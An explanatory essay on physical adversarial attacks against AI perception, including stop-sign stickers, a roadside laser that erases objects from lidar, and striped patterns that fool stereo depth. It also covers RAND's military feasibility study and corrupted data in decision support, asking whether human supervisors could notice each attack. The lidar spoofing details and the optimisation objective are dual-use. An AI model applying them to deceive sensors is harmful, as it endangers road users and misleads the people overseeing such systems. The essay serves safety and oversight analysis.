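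Averaging four readings with independent errors would bring *d′* back from 1 to 2, if there is time to take them.

Noise can also force the attacker to make a larger shift. If doubling the noise forces the attacker to double the shift to affect the AI, *d′* stays at 2 and the shift is no harder for the supervisor to detect. In field tests, attackers have dealt with this problem in different ways.

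### Stickers on road signs

The best-known early field test is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a neural network would classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Changes too faint for people to see would have been useless, because a camera might not pick them up either. The researchers instead searched for a visible pattern δ that would work from many viewpoints:

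$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[J\big(f(x+T(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask *M* confines the pattern to sticker-shaped areas, and the first term keeps it small. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term measures how far the classifier *f* is from giving the wrong answer *y*\*, averaged over photographs *x* taken at different distances, angles and light levels. *T* adjusts the pattern to match the sign's position in each photograph.

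The network misclassified the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had built the network themselves, and it did not control the car.

Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and made them resemble graffiti, which they expected people to ignore. A bystander, or a remote supervisor with a sharp video feed, would see the stickers and could still read the sign. The supervisor would get a more useful warning from seeing that the car was not slowing down.

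People's ratings of how natural such images look depend heavily on the attack's design. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged altered images one at a time. They called images with an ordinary adversarial patch natural and realistic 19% of the time, compared with 81% for images in which the attack imitated a natural style, such as wear or dirt. They saw no unaltered images, so the ratings can't show how often people would wrongly suspect one. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) assumes that people easily detect and remove unnatural-looking attacks. The low ratings for ordinary patches are consistent with easy detection, if looking unnatural is enough to arouse suspicion.

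Commercial cars have proved harder to fool than laboratory classifiers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published attacks designed to stop cars from detecting signs and tested them on four car models from leading brands. They had no access to the cars' software and designed their stickers using publicly available AI models. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

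One reason is that the cars remember a sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, the attack must work every time the car could detect it. If a car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works on 85% of them, it hides the sign on only about 20% of approaches. The car needs to detect a false sign only once, so a poster that fools the camera on 15% of those chances would produce a false sign on about 80% of approaches.

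Drivers can check a car's sign display against the road. The mismatch is clear when the dashboard shows a speed limit with no matching sign outside, or when it omits one that the driver happened to see. This check helps less when the attacker puts up a convincing poster.

### Objects erased from lidar data

Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and software turns the measurements into a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker can overpower the reflections with another laser. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that finds a moving car's lidar with an infrared camera, aims at it with a motor and fires rapid laser pulses to erase objects from the lidar's data.

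Some newer lidars recognise their own pulses, probably by the interval between two of them. The researchers fired laser pulses so rapidly that some matched this interval by chance. They used partial knowledge of the lidar's scanning pattern to decide when to let their laser cool.

The device could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. One version of the attack kept objects hidden at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers took as its braking distance. The car would cover those 90 metres in about 5.4 seconds. The student pilots in the spoofing simulator took 47 seconds on average to respond to false readings, although a driver watching the road has a simpler task.

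In another test, a vehicle running real self-driving software failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and hit a mock parked car. According to their project page, Sato and colleagues ran the removal test on a private road at night, at 5 km/h to avoid damage. They have therefore shown erasure at 60 km/h, but have shown it causing a crash only at 5 km/h.

A bystander would not see the infrared beam, though they might notice the equipment beside the road. Someone in the car would see the obstacle and could brake. A remote supervisor with a camera feed could do the same if the delay was short. A supervisor with only the lidar picture would not see the obstacle.

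Even then, a supervisor who knows what a normal picture looks like might notice a hole in it. The attack removed over 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, which should include much of the scenery behind the object. The researchers did not test whether supervisors would notice.

Attackers can also fool lidar without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirror-like surfaces can create phantom obstacles or hide real ones, and reports that this led to dangerous driving behaviour in self-driving software. A bystander can see a mirror, but it may not look suspicious because glass and polished metal are common on streets. People without specialist knowledge also can't tell from a mirror's appearance how it will affect lidar readings.

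### Stripes that change the apparent distance

Some cars, drones and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them, because nearer points shift more. The calculation goes wrong when a pattern repeats. If *C*(*x*, *d*) measures how badly the pictures match at point *x* for a shift of *d*, and the pattern repeats every *s* pixels, then

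$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for any whole number *n*. Several shifts fit about equally well. Suppose the true shift is 50 pixels, which for a particular pair of cameras means 7 metres. If stripes repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 60 also fits and gives about 5.8 metres, while a shift of 40 gives 8.75.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's team at the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it calculated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. A small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. The announcement gives no success rates.

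Not every repeated pattern fools the software. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a simple repeating patch 7 metres away, and the software estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. The paper therefore designed patterns with particular gaps between the stripes. The two results came from different systems and patterns, so the weakness may be widespread even if not every striped surface is dangerous.

A bystander would see the stripes or the projected checkerboard, and a remote supervisor would see them on the camera feed. Neither is likely to misjudge the distance by matching the wrong stripes, because people also judge distance from things like an object's size and surroundings. Both would notice a car braking for no visible reason. A display of the calculated distances could show part of the car ahead jutting out.

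That would reveal an error, but not necessarily an attack, because ordinary fences can have the same effect. A supervisor who flagged every striped surface would raise many false alarms. If the supervisor only has to prevent a collision, it matters less whether the cause is an attack, and Rampazzi treats the problem as one of both safety and security. The team's defences change how the software handles repeated patterns, which protects against both an attacker's painted stripes and ordinary fences.

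### RAND's case that the threat is smaller than it looks

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested how practical such attacks would be in war. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable asset from an AI system that combines camera images, radar images and intercepted communications. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett et al., 2022), concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies.

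Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence is a field test. They filmed a Jeep from a drone, with adversarial patches on the vehicle and the ground, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detection models. Patches added digitally to the images had reduced detection almost to zero. Physical patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working when the drone rose above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. For long-range surveillance, they estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field. An analyst who looked at the right image would presumably notice a patch that size.

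They add that even if a patch worked on 99% of video frames, the AI would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. But the errors are probably related, because the same patch is in every frame, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

The argument that attackers would know too little about the system is weaker. In a test with small images, a simple model's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. The researchers say that either drop would be enough to disrupt operations. They suspect that the attacker could easily build a good substitute model because the images were so uniform, so secrecy might help more with more varied images.

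They also argue that an enemy can often do better with simpler methods. In recordings of Mandarin speech, software identified the speaker correctly 82% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70% under a sophisticated adversarial attack, to 56% with added static, and to 32% with a reduced sampling rate. But they had borrowed the sophisticated attack from research on transcription software, so the comparison understates what an attack designed for speaker identification could do.

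Combining sensors is their other main defence, since a printed patch doesn't affect radar, but they acknowledge that it has to be done well. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, it had lidar, radar and cameras, but its software discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her. A majority vote would not have helped, because two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, similarly describes how erasing objects from lidar data can lead to a collision when lidar dominates the combined result.

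The most important detail for human supervision is that, in RAND's scenario, people check only the objects that the AI has detected. If an attack hides an asset, no analyst is asked to look at it. If staff also spot-checked 1% of the material in which the AI had found nothing, and recognised 64% of the hidden assets they came across, they would find fewer than 1 in 150 of all hidden assets. According to RAND, how quickly anyone discovers such an attack depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks, or statistical alerts.

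A decoy reaches the analysts because the AI reports it as a target, but it may still succeed by wasting their time. The study left decoys and attacks on data inside military networks for later work, so its conclusion covers only part of what an enemy might do.

### Corrupted data in military decision support

Decision support systems combine intelligence from many sources and recommend actions. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) note in *The Data Is the Target* that the US military has used one, the Maven Smart System, for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. They warn that relying on AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy.

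Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a plausible system that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, then gives an analyst a ranked list of targets with sources, confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. Spoofed sensor data could put the wrong target on the list. The analyst would struggle to verify the recommendation independently under time pressure, and the system would have narrowed the options before anyone was asked to decide.

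The analyst is more like a supervisor who can see KataGo's estimated chance of winning but not the Go board.

In an opinion piece for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argued that attacks aimed at AI mostly do not affect people, who can still read a stop sign with tape on it, and that people can correct the machine if they are directly involved. He was less hopeful about intelligence gathering, where there is too much data for people to examine. Some sensors also analyse data on the spot and may not keep the original image, so an analyst who suspects manipulation may have no image to check.

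Danks's optimism about directly involved supervisors is better suited to altered road signs than to altered medical scans, because radiologists mistook almost all the tumours that researchers had inserted for real ones.

Enemy deception is only one reason for bad data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes others: some units report their positions poorly, a single sensor can flood the system with readings from one area, and some enemies are better than others at avoiding observation. A strange recommendation therefore has many possible causes besides deception. Operators also can't always easily see when an AI's performance has deteriorated. The paper recommends training and certifying operators and recording incidents, which would at least give operators some of the feedback that Go players get from a finished game.

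These works are expert argument, and none measures how often military staff notice corrupted data. They also conflict less with RAND's assessment than they first appear to, because Zhang and colleagues asked whether an enemy could hide objects with attacks designed for neural networks, while the works on decision support cover false data of any kind. If static, decoys or false radar signals work better than adversarial patches, that is reassuring about neural networks but not about supervisors. Zhang and colleagues note that false radar signals could fool people as well as AI.

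### Having a blind spot and seeing it exploited

The Go experiments show that a system far stronger than any human can have serious blind spots. They also suggest, less directly, that an ordinary player could notice someone exploiting them. The evidence for blind spots carries over to sensors much better than the evidence for human detection.

The striped patterns are the closest physical parallel to KataGo's failures on rings. In both cases, a method that usually works fails on a particular shape, even without hidden data or a broken rule, and different systems share the fault.

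The low success rate on commercial cars is only weak evidence against this. The automated cyclic attack also transferred poorly to Leela Zero, but a person using the same strategy could beat it. The cars may be safer than the laboratory models, but the failure of attacks designed for other software can't show that.

Lidar spoofing is different, because the driving software may respond sensibly to false data about the road. Like GPS spoofing, it shows that a sensor is vulnerable but provides little evidence about blind spots in the AI.

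Human detection depends on three conditions that Go provides automatically: an accurate view of what matters, the ability to judge it better than the machine does, and enough time to act. A driver approaching a stop sign with stickers on it can see the sign and judge it better than the machine, and may have time to act. A remote supervisor looking at lidar data with an object erased lacks an accurate view. Military analysts may lack all three conditions.

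None of these field tests used an adversarial policy, so they don't cover the attack most like the one on KataGo. In a physical version of that attack, a second drone would wear down the delivery drone's battery by approaching it in lawful ways. Even a supervisor who checked the inputs against an independent channel would find nothing false.
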